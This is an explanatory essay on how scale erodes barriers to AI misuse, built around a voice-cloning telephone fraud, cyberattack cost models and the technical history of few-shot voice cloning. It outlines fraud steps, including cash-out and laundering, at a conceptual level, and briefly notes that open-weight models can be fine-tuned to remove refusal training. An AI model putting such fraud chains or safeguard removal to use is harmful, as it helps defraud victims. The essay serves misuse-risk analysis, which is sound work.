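# Which barriers to AI misuse erode with scale and which persist

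## What counts as a barrier to misuse, and what it means for one to erode

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It differs from malfunction, where a system fails or acts in ways its makers did not intend, and from side effects of wide adoption, such as lost jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides AI risks into these three categories. Its misuse category covers fraud and blackmail with generated images or voices, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

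A barrier is anything a would-be attacker must have or overcome before a harmful act can succeed. A fraudster, for example, may lack a recording of the voice they want to imitate, or a bank account that can safely take the proceeds. Motive is a separate factor, and a low barrier leads to no harm if nobody wants to cross it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats the likelihood of misuse as depending on people's intentions as well as their skills and resources.

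Some barriers to misuse get lower as AI models improve, and much of that improvement comes from scale, meaning growth in the models' computing power, training data and size. Scaling can also improve a model without making it bigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress during 2025 to further training after the initial stage and to extra computing power when models are used.

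### A telephone fraud, step by step

In one kind of fraud, a caller imitates a daughter's voice and persuades her parent to send money immediately. There are recorded cases of this, and of company executives authorising transfers of millions to impostors. The fraudster has to choose a victim, obtain a sample of the right voice, clone it, hold the conversation, receive the money, and launder it.

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed. The idea comes from computer security, where the defence company Lockheed Martin describes an intrusion in seven stages, from reconnaissance of the target to the intended theft or damage. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, extends the idea to misuse in general: harm often requires a chain of tasks, and AI models help with only some of them. In the telephone fraud,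 a model makes the voice clone and may help with the talking, but the fraud also needs a bank to let the payment through, which a better model does not by itself provide.

The bottleneck is the barrier that currently limits an attack, so easing any other barrier changes little. Security researchers often use the word more loosely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses it for any stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker, so one attack chain may contain several. The narrower sense suits forecasting better because it identifies the barrier whose erosion would change the amount of harm.

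Uplift is how much better an attacker does with an AI system than with the tools available without it. Impostors were phoning grandparents and pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning existed, so the uplift from cloning is only what it adds to that older fraud. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Voice cloning gives capability uplift to a novice who could never mimic anyone, but mostly throughput uplift to a gang that already has a skilled mimic.

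Organisations that measure uplift define it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments that give some people AI access and withhold it from others, compares their definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines uplift in terms of bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. The word also implies a gain, although a trial may find none, or a loss. Under the paper's guidelines, researchers should specify the population and the comparison. This is good advice outside laboratories too, because a forecaster learns very little from "AI gives uplift to voice fraud" without knowing who the fraudster is and whether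 the alternative was a human mimic, last year's cloning tool or nothing.

### Steps in a row and routes side by side

The chance that the whole fraud succeeds is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each factor is the chance that one step succeeds given that the earlier steps have. This product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the bank stops nineteen in twenty such payments, the fraud succeeds only one time in twenty, even if the clone, the conversation and the laundering are all perfect. Making the other steps easier still helps while they have room to improve, but it adds almost nothing once they are close to certain to succeed.

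By contrast, when several routes lead to the same end, an attacker needs only one and can take the easiest. The fraudster could get a recording of the daughter's voice from a public video or from a call with her. Closing one route therefore achieves little unless the next one is much harder. For the same reason, when AI makes a route easier, it matters only if that route becomes easier than the ones attackers already use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes a related point when it warns that bad actors may have existing tools that serve them better than AI models do.

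Real attacks combine the two patterns. All six steps are required, but most can be done in more than one way. To win the parent's trust, for example, an attacker could use the clone, a human mimic or a message from a stolen account. An attack is therefore hard if at least one step is hard however it is done, or if many modest costs add up to more than the crime would earn. Someone who mistakes required steps for alternatives will expect catastrophe from every new capability, while someone who makes the opposite mistake will trust a safeguard that attackers can bypass.

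### Four kinds of barrier

Barriers differ in what an attacker lacks, and this turns out to matter a good deal for whether scale can supply it.

Target-specific data is information about a particular victim or the person the attacker imitates, such as voice recordings, photographs or the layout of a company's network. It differs from pooled data, which describes many other people or cases and from which a model learns what they have in common. The amount of target-specific data an attack needs can determine whether it is a practical threat. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) observe in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people, would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of video.

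Computing power means access to specialised chips, whether owned or rented. Skill is the ability to carry out a step, such as operating the software, persuading a suspicious parent, or growing a culture in a laboratory. Part of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and written instructions do not fully convey it.

The remaining barriers are money, audiences, materials, and checks by other people, all of which lie outside the model. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) points out, for example, that AI can produce propaganda but not an audience that trusts it. It can also explain uranium enrichment without providing a centrifuge. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that existing controls on physical materials may affect real-world risk substantially more than the model does.

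The telephone fraud runs into all four kinds.

| Step | What the fraudster needs | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | A person with money and a close tie to someone whose voice is within reach | Data about the target |
| Obtain a voice sample | Recordings of that voice | Data about the target |
| Make the clone | A trained model, a machine to run it on, and the know-how to use it | Computing power; skill |
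| Hold the conversation | Quick and believable talk, and a listener who does not check the story | Skill; outside the model |
| Receive the money | An account, and a bank that lets the payment through | Outside the model |
| Launder the money | People or services willing to move it on | Outside the model |

Some barriers are hard to sort. A company's refusal to let its model help with fraud, for instance, is software, but it belongs with the checks by other people because people at the company decided on it. How long such a refusal lasts depends on who has a copy of the model.

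### Training, fine-tuning, running, and open weights

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than the developer choosing them by hand. For each example, the model produces an output, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the weights hold general patterns, such as how words follow one another or how a voice rises at the end of a question.

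The expensive stage is the first, pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-training a leading general-purpose system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and it puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In fine-tuning, someone trains the finished model further on a small amount of new data, which adjusts its weights for a particular task. This takes far less data, computing power, time and money. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Running the model, called inference, applies the weights to a new input without changing them.

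A fraudster therefore does not repeat the expensive training, because the voice model's developer has already trained it on pooled recordings of many speakers. Such a model costs far less than a leading general-purpose system. The fraudster only needs to add one more voice. Older methods fine-tune the model on recordings of that person. Few-shot cloning takes one or a few samples as input when the model runs and requires no further training.

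Who can take these last steps depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the weights (the model's trained parameters) stay on the company's computers, and users send requests over the internet. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. They can also fine-tune it without any company observing them, including to undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

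Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Websites that host models can take one down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a saved copy. Open weights have legitimate benefits, especially for researchers and people who could never afford to train a model themselves. They also weaken barriers to misuse by giving everyone the result of pre-training at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that in late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests of capability.

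### What "the barrier fell" can mean

When people say a barrier has fallen, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say a barrier has eroded may mean that the best-equipped actor can now do the step it blocked. A laboratory demonstration is enough to establish this. Goldstein and Sastry use "plausibility" for the corresponding question of whether a system can do the thing even once. They separate this from how well the system does it and whether anyone uses it that way in practice.

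A barrier to misuse may also be said to have eroded when ordinary actors, not only the best-funded ones, can get past it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why this usually comes later. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, every training budget buys better performance (the performance effect), and any given level of performance costs less to reach (the access effect). Tucker and colleagues had earlier derived the same two effects for data instead of money. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, and people with less money reach it after a delay called the diffusion lag. Open weights can shorten the lag because nobody has to pay for the training again. For voice cloning, the lag has already passed. Many tools for making synthetic media are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and work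 anonymously.

"Ordinary" needs to be defined each time. CSIS describes the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor as a gate, and whatever that actor already has as a ladder to which AI adds rungs. The same added rungs may bring an expert group to the gate but leave a novice far below it. The gate's height represents only difficulty, so an outcome that is easy to reach may be mild or terrible.

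The strongest claim is that the step no longer limits the harm. This depends on the whole chain, so it can become true without any change in the step itself. If banks started holding suspicious payments for a day, voice cloning would immediately stop being the limiting step, even though it cost the same as before. Cloning can also become free for everyone without increasing losses, if getting the money was always the hard part. Establishing this claim requires evidence of actual harm, which is scarce for voice fraud because there are hardly any systematic statistics and victims are often too embarrassed to report it.

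A barrier to misuse erodes when the resources needed to overcome it fall towards zero, shifts when another step becomes the bottleneck, and persists when it remains even as models improve.

### The forecasting question

Evidence from one date can be used to predict which barriers will be gone some years later only if the prediction names an actor and defines "gone". Even then, prediction is likely to be difficult. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's measured performance, which rises smoothly, from its capabilities in the world, which may appear abruptly, so a smooth performance curve can fail to show when a capability will appear. The U.S. AI Safety Institute regards the amount of data, computing power and parameters as useful rules of thumb, but considers their relationship to the potential for misuse uncertain.

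Tucker and colleagues argue that when a capability spreads, defensive tools also spread and improve, so the net effect on misuse depends on how quickly defenders adopt them and whether the field favours attack or defence. Trends in AI alone are therefore not enough to predict that effect. Someone forecasting the telephone fraud would have to judge how soon a person with a laptop will be able to make a convincing clone, and whether banks will be stopping the payment by then.

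## How bottleneck analysis finds the step that limits an attack

Bottleneck analysis is the search for the part of a system that holds back the rest. Historians and economists developed its main ideas while studying technologies such as electric power, and security researchers have more recently applied them to attacks.

### The part that falls behind

In *Networks of power* (1983), the historian Thomas P. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a technological system that has fallen behind the others and keeps the system from reaching its goal. In military language, a salient is a forward bulge in a front line, so a reverse salient is a stretch where the line sags back.

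His best-known case is Thomas Edison's electricity supply. Edison's system ran on low-voltage direct current, which was expensive to send over a distance, so a power station could serve only nearby customers. Better lamps would not have helped anyone beyond the reach of the wires. Edison added a third wire, tried other arrangements of generators and used storage batteries, but these changes did not remove the basic limit. A different system, based on alternating current, eventually removed it.

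The essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes inventors and businesses as highly attuned to whatever stood in the way of further progress. This makes it hard to forecast how long a bottleneck will last, because the current bottleneck is also where the most people are looking for a solution. The solution may be a different method altogether, as Edison found, so a barrier can look permanent to anyone who studies only the existing method.

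*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses a related idea in a mathematical model to explain why the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage, typically about 20%, each time total production doubles. In the model, a technology's total cost is the sum of the costs of its components, some of which depend on others. At each step, somebody picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and for everything that depends on it, and keeps the change only if the combined cost of that group falls.

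Improvement is much slower when components depend on each other. Suppose each component already costs a tenth of its maximum possible cost, and a change is equally likely to give it any cost from zero to that maximum. A random change to a component that stands alone lowers its cost one time in ten. If the change also affects two other components, it succeeds only when the three new costs total less than the three old ones, which happens about once in 220 tries.

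After many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of attempts and

α = 1 / (γ d*).

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The easiest way to improve a component is the one that changes the fewest components at once. The design complexity, d*, is the largest of these minimum counts across all components. The slowest-improving component therefore sets the long-run rate for the whole technology. If γd* is 1, the cost halves with every doubling of attempts, while if it is 3, the cost falls by only about 20%. The total number of components does not affect α, so a technology with hundreds of parts can improve quickly as long as each part can be improved without changing many others.

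When one component lags far behind the others, it comes to make up most of the total cost. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, the total cost then stays flat for long periods, with an occasional large drop when that component finally improves. A forecaster who extrapolates from a flat period will miss the drop.

In the telephone fraud, the voice clone is nearly independent of the other components, so a fraudster can switch to a better cloning tool without changing the victim, the story or the bank account. Laundering depends on banks, helpers and what the police are watching, and a change to one often forces changes to the others. By the logic of the model, cloning should get cheaper faster than laundering. This is only an analogy, because the model doesn't include anyone trying to push costs back up, as banks and police do.

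### When some of the work becomes free

Economists have worked out how much a whole process gains when part of it costs nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to happen, which they call weak links. In simplified form, output is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance (unrelated to the α above). The crucial number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 the tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. As σ rises, one task can stand in for another more easily.

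Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The inner exponent is then about −2.3, so an enormous amount of one task adds almost nothing to the sum in the brackets. The outer exponent is negative too, which means that a smaller sum gives a larger output. Making a task free therefore removes one drag on output, and the drag from every other task remains. If the tasks that become free accounted for a share s of total costs, and the amounts of all other tasks stay the same, output grows by the factor

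(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti consider two cases for the US economy, one in which AI makes all software work free and one in which it makes all cognitive work free.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain if software (2% of the economy) is free | Gain if cognitive work (a third of the economy) is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
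| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, free cognitive work raises output by only about 18%. At σ = 1, the gain would be infinite because no task would be essential.

So the result is only as reliable as the assumption about substitution. Jones and Tonetti support this assumption with studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, since the estimates also include the effect of firms automating new tasks. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other work, its share should have risen.

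A factory trial shows the same effect more simply. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot took over the soldering of motor cables from a worker who also had two other jobs. Throughput at that stage rose by 81 to 99%. But the stage had taken only about a tenth of the time needed to make a motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

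Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. By the same reasoning, continued improvements in voice cloning should add less and less to fraud, and the larger gains should come when AI takes over another step. The 87% figure is shaky because it relies on a list of automated tasks that the economists got from ChatGPT, and when they halve the pace of automation in that list, the advantage of machines over people nearly vanishes.

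How long the remaining weak links will last is more disputed. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. The formula cannot settle this, since it gives the gain from freeing a given set of tasks but not when anyone will free the next one.

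Nobody seems to have estimated σ for fraud. It must be close to zero for some pairs of steps, since no number of cloned voices can replace a bank account. It is higher for others, because a persuasive caller can get by with a mediocre clone, and a gang can make up for a low success rate by phoning more people.

### The arithmetic of a fraud

Suppose, as an invented example, that one telephone fraud takes 100 units of money and effort. Finding a victim and getting a voice sample takes 5, cloning the voice takes 40, making the calls takes 20, and cash-out (receiving and laundering the money) takes 35. If cloning becomes free, the fraud still takes 60.

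| Step | Cost before | Cost with a free clone | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sample | 5 | 5 | 8% |
| Clone | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Calls | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| Cash-out | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | |

A gang with a budget of 6,000 could previously afford 60 attempts and can now afford 100, or 1.67 times as many. Cash-out's share of the cost has risen from 35% to 58%, although its price hasn't changed. If AI also made the calls free, the gang could afford 150 attempts. Even if everything except cash-out were free, it could afford only 171.

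All this assumes that the gang can buy as much cash-out as it wants. Suppose instead that its accounts can take only 60 payments a month and that it was already making 60. A free clone then produces no additional completed frauds. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, this is the case where σ is zero, and there is no gain, however large a share of the work becomes free. The gang still saves 2,400 a month, which it may use to bid for more accounts, and frauds that used to lose money may now be worth attempting. How much extra fraud follows depends on how many more accounts are available at a higher price, and estimating that requires evidence.

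Attempts also fail. Suppose the chance of getting a usable sample is 0.9, of making a convincing clone 0.5, of persuading the parent 0.2, and of getting the money out 0.3, each given that the earlier steps have worked. The chance of complete success is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 27 frauds in every thousand attempts. A perfect clone would double this to 54. So would doubling the chance of cash-out from 0.3 to 0.6. In a product, the same proportional improvement has the same effect at whatever step it occurs, and the steps differ only in how much room they leave. The clone can double the result at most, while a perfect caller could multiply it by five.

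The gains from savings and from higher success rates multiply. If the clone becomes both free and perfect, the gang makes 1.67 times as many attempts and each is twice as likely to work, so it completes 3.3 times as many frauds, provided it has enough accounts to receive the money.

The example has no single obvious bottleneck. Cloning was the most expensive step, the conversation fails most often, and a shortage of accounts may cap the total regardless of the other steps. Anyone applying the method has to find out what attackers run short of. For example, a gang with little money benefits most from a cheaper clone, while one with few promising victims needs a better caller.

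### Costing real cyberattacks

Rodriguez and colleagues did this kind of costing for cyberattacks in March 2025. They worried that AI would make it cheap to complete stages that have traditionally taken months of expert work, which only well-funded groups could afford. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, because it tracks the price of a representative basket of attacks as AI models improve.

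Their framework has four stages:

1. Assemble the basket of attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack.
3. Build tests of whether an AI model can reduce the cost of those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much cheaper the model makes attacks.

The team chose seven types of attack for the basket after analysing more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past incidents. Phishing tricks people with fraudulent messages, malware is harmful software, and denial-of-service attacks overwhelm a system with traffic. Man-in-the-middle attacks intercept communications. SQL injection and cross-site scripting exploit weaknesses in websites, and zero-day attacks use undisclosed flaws.

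The team identified bottlenecks by combining incident data with a survey of ten Google security experts. The experts considered thirteen historical attacks that had done, or could have done, exceptional damage, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase of an attack, they estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

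| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tool) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the theft or damage itself) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to break in) | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

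On these averages, if weaponization were free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. The 10% threshold is generous, though, since a phase that just meets it is hardly a bottleneck in the strict sense. If that phase became free, the budget would pay for only 11% more attacks.

The team tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, succeeding 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Current models are far more capable at this work.

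The cost survey has held up better. Existing tests of AI hacking focused on exploitation, which took about a tenth of the resources in these attacks, and mostly did not cover reconnaissance, which took nearly a fifth. A developer who tested only exploitation could have missed the change that most affected an attacker's budget.

### From steps to expected losses

The amount of harm depends on more than costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The group, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine such models, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

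Each model divides an attack into as many as fourteen steps and multiplies their chances of success, as in the fraud example. When an attacker can try two methods for the same step, the model combines their chances. If the methods are independent and succeed with probabilities A and B, at least one works with probability A + B − AB. Two methods that each work 30% of the time therefore give the attacker a 51% chance of completing the step.

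The numbers vary widely in quality. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues took figures from law enforcement, security companies, government agencies and news coverage, and one specialist reviewed each model. Good data are rare because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. To add the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular problems from two standard hacking tests. They answered, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and answered again. This took so long that the team did it for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values.

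The researchers could compare the human and simulated experts on the ransomware model, where their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

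With the AI available in late 2025, expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the two lower results partly to a quirk in how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the models. In their explanations, the simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks, with much greater capabilities becoming available once AI got past them. This pattern resembles the sudden drops in McNerney's simulations.

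Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which seems right given the tenfold disagreement. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who expect very different losses from AI-assisted ransomware can compare their estimates factor by factor. They may find, for instance, that they agree on every step of the attack and differ only on how many new criminals it will attract.

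### Where the method goes wrong

Attackers can bypass a bottleneck. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, and demanded money for both. Murray and colleagues note that it now increasingly just steals the data. Such an attack doesn't involve encryption, so the difficulty of encrypting files no longer matters. Each SaferAI model follows one attack path and leaves out most possible responses by defenders, so the models need rebuilding whenever criminals change their methods.

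AI can also merge steps whose costs an analyst has estimated separately. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI can run several neighbouring steps without handing the work back to a person. Because handovers have a cost, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better if AI already does the steps on either side. As AI improves, the gains are therefore small for a while, then large when a whole run of steps becomes automatic. In the telephone fraud, cloning the voice and holding the conversation are neighbouring steps, so assessing them separately could understate AI's overall effect.

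An attacker can also move effort from an automated step to the others, a gain that the simple cost table leaves out. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a fraudster has ten hours for each victim and spends four on the clone and six on preparing the conversation. If the clone no longer takes any time, all ten hours can go to the conversation. If the chance of persuading the parent rises in proportion to preparation, it increases by two thirds, on top of any gain from the clone itself. The extra hours would probably help less than the first six, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

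Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' earnings, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Similarly, people who supply bank accounts to fraudsters might charge more as the rest of the fraud gets cheaper. Higher prices would limit the number of frauds for a time, but they would also attract more suppliers. Prices for such services could therefore be a useful sign of where the bottleneck lies.

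Bottleneck analysis also relies on guesswork. Rodriguez and colleagues call the costing of attack steps subjective and dependent on context, and their own figures support this. The average cost of the final phase, actions on objectives, is $525,000 with SolarWinds in the sample and $16,500 without it. They also base costs on a salaried expert at Google, which is an odd measure for criminals, who may buy a ready-made tool for a fraction of what it would cost to develop. In the SaferAI exercise, one expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Errors of this size need not change the ranking of steps if the gaps between them are wide. Weaponization is probably more expensive than installation, but the order of exploitation and delivery, at 10% and 8%, could easily be the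 reverse.

The most serious difficulty is deciding whose chain to analyze. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. He gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

This is consistent with the fraud calculation, in which the remaining links protect the victim, because an attacker needs every step of the attack to work, while a defender needs every part of the defence to hold. Suppose a company has 20 independent points of entry, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 18%. If AI makes flaws easier to find and raises the chance at every point to 5%, the chance that at least one has such a flaw rises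 to 64%.

The steps that remain after a break-in depend on the attacker's goal. A thief still has to find something valuable, get it out and turn it into money, and AI may do little to help with turning it into money. Someone who only wants to shut down a hospital's computers can skip that step and may be nearly finished once inside. An analysis of attacks for profit will therefore tend to overstate how well the remaining barriers protect against attackers who want to cause destruction.

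## Voice cloning: from hours of recordings to seconds

Making the clone is the step in the telephone fraud with the best published history, because researchers usually reported how much speech each new method required. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a model that reads text aloud in one person's voice could need about 20 hours of that person's recordings, while a model trained on 108 people together needed only about 20 minutes from each. The team, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, then used samples of a few minutes or even a few seconds to add voices that were not in the model's training data.

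A radio presenter may have 20 hours of speech online. The daughter in the telephone fraud almost certainly has less, though she might have 20 minutes, and most people have at least a few seconds.

The 108 speakers together supplied about 36 hours, less than twice what a single speaker had to supply. Each could supply less because speakers of a language pronounce most words in roughly the same way, pause in similar places and let their voices fall at the end of a statement. A model trained on one person has to learn all of this, as well as the voice itself, from that person's recordings.

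### Shared parameters and a speaker embedding

The Baidu model has two groups of parameters. W is the large set of weights that all speakers share. Each speaker s also has an embedding eₛ, a short list of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about that voice. For a text t, the model produces the audio f(t, s; W, eₛ). Training looks for the values of W and of the embeddings that minimise

E[ L( f(t, s; W, eₛ), a ) ],

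where a is the real recording of speaker s saying t, L measures how far the generated audio is from the real one, and E is an average over all the speakers and their recordings.

Because all speakers share W, it mostly captures what their voices have in common, while the embeddings capture the differences. The model received no labels for speakers' sex or origin, but the embeddings still grouped by sex and accent. When the researchers took a British man's embedding, subtracted the average for men and added the average for women, the model produced a British woman's voice.

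W had about 25 million parameters, while an embedding had 128 or 512, depending on the method. Cloning a new speaker's voice therefore only requires estimating a few hundred numbers from recordings. But Arık and colleagues got better clones by adjusting W as well, and concluded that some information about individual voices remains outside the embeddings.

### Two ways to add a voice

One method, speaker adaptation, fine-tunes the model on samples of the new voice. It can change only the embedding or the whole model, and it requires a transcript of each sample.

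The other method, speaker encoding, uses a second network to produce an embedding directly from the samples, with no transcript and no further training. The team first trained the main model on the pooled speakers, which gave an embedding for each speaker, and then trained the second network to reproduce those embeddings from short samples. Training both networks together from the start worked badly because the second network drifted towards an average voice.

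Listeners rated how similar each clone was to the real speaker on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | Time to clone a voice | Similarity with 1 sample | Similarity with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, embedding only | About 8 hours | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Adaptation, whole model | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Encoding | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.48 | 2.85 |
| Encoding, after tuning both networks together | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.59 | 2.77 |

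Adjusting only the embedding took longest, even though it changed the fewest parameters, because it needed far more iterations to converge. Encoding cut the time to seconds, but the cloned voice was slightly less similar to the original.

On the same scale, two real recordings of one person scored 3.91 and recordings of two different people scored 1.52. A clone from one sample scored a little under halfway between a stranger and the real person, and the best clone from ten samples scored about two thirds of the way. More recordings of the target still helped in 2018, especially when used to adjust the whole model.

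A second experiment provides the clearest evidence that cloning depended on the pooled data. The main model had learned from 2,484 speakers and 820 hours of speech. When the team trained a model on just 84 speakers and adjusted only the embedding, clones from 100 samples scored 2.37, no better than the 2.42 for clones from one sample. The researchers attributed this to the lack of variety among the 84 speakers. An embedding can describe a new voice only in terms of differences the model has already learned, so extra recordings of the target don't help if the pool is too narrow. Clones from one sample scored higher with the large pool (2.66) than clones from 100 samples did with the small one (2.37). The two experiments used different test speakers and recordings of different quality, so the size of that gap is only a rough guide.

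### Cloning as continuation

Five years later, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented VALL-E, a system that cloned a voice from three seconds of speech. The Microsoft team borrowed its method from language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

VALL-E relies on an audio codec, a program that compresses sound into codes and converts them back. The codec divides each second of speech into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. Each code is chosen from 1,024 possibilities. The first code in each frame carries the most information, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the other seven add finer detail. One network predicts the first codes one after another, and a second network fills in the rest.

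In training, the start of a recording serves as the prompt for what follows. The speaker normally stays the same throughout, so a model has to keep to the voice in the prompt to predict the continuation well. To clone someone's voice, a user supplies the codes for three seconds of that person's speech, its transcript, and the new text. The model then continues the recording with the new words, without any change to its weights. When the researchers removed the prompt from the first network, the similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

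VALL-E's developers trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by more than 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours because they needed clean studio recordings with accurate transcripts. VALL-E could learn from noisier audio and from transcripts made by speech-recognition software, so its developers could use far more existing speech.

The comparison was with YourTTS, then the best system for cloning voices it had not trained on.

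| Test on audiobook speech | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, judged by listeners (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| Similarity, judged by software (−1 to 1) | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Words wrong, according to speech-recognition software | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

In listeners' similarity ratings, VALL-E closed nearly nine tenths of the gap between YourTTS and real recordings, though only six people rated the 40 speakers. On a second set of speakers with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81, YourTTS 3.70 and real recordings 4.29, but YourTTS had an advantage because it had trained on most of those speakers. VALL-E also differed from YourTTS in design as well as data, so the extra recordings may not account for all of the gain.

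Wang and colleagues also believed that larger models and more data could almost solve the problem of cloning an unfamiliar voice from a short sample.

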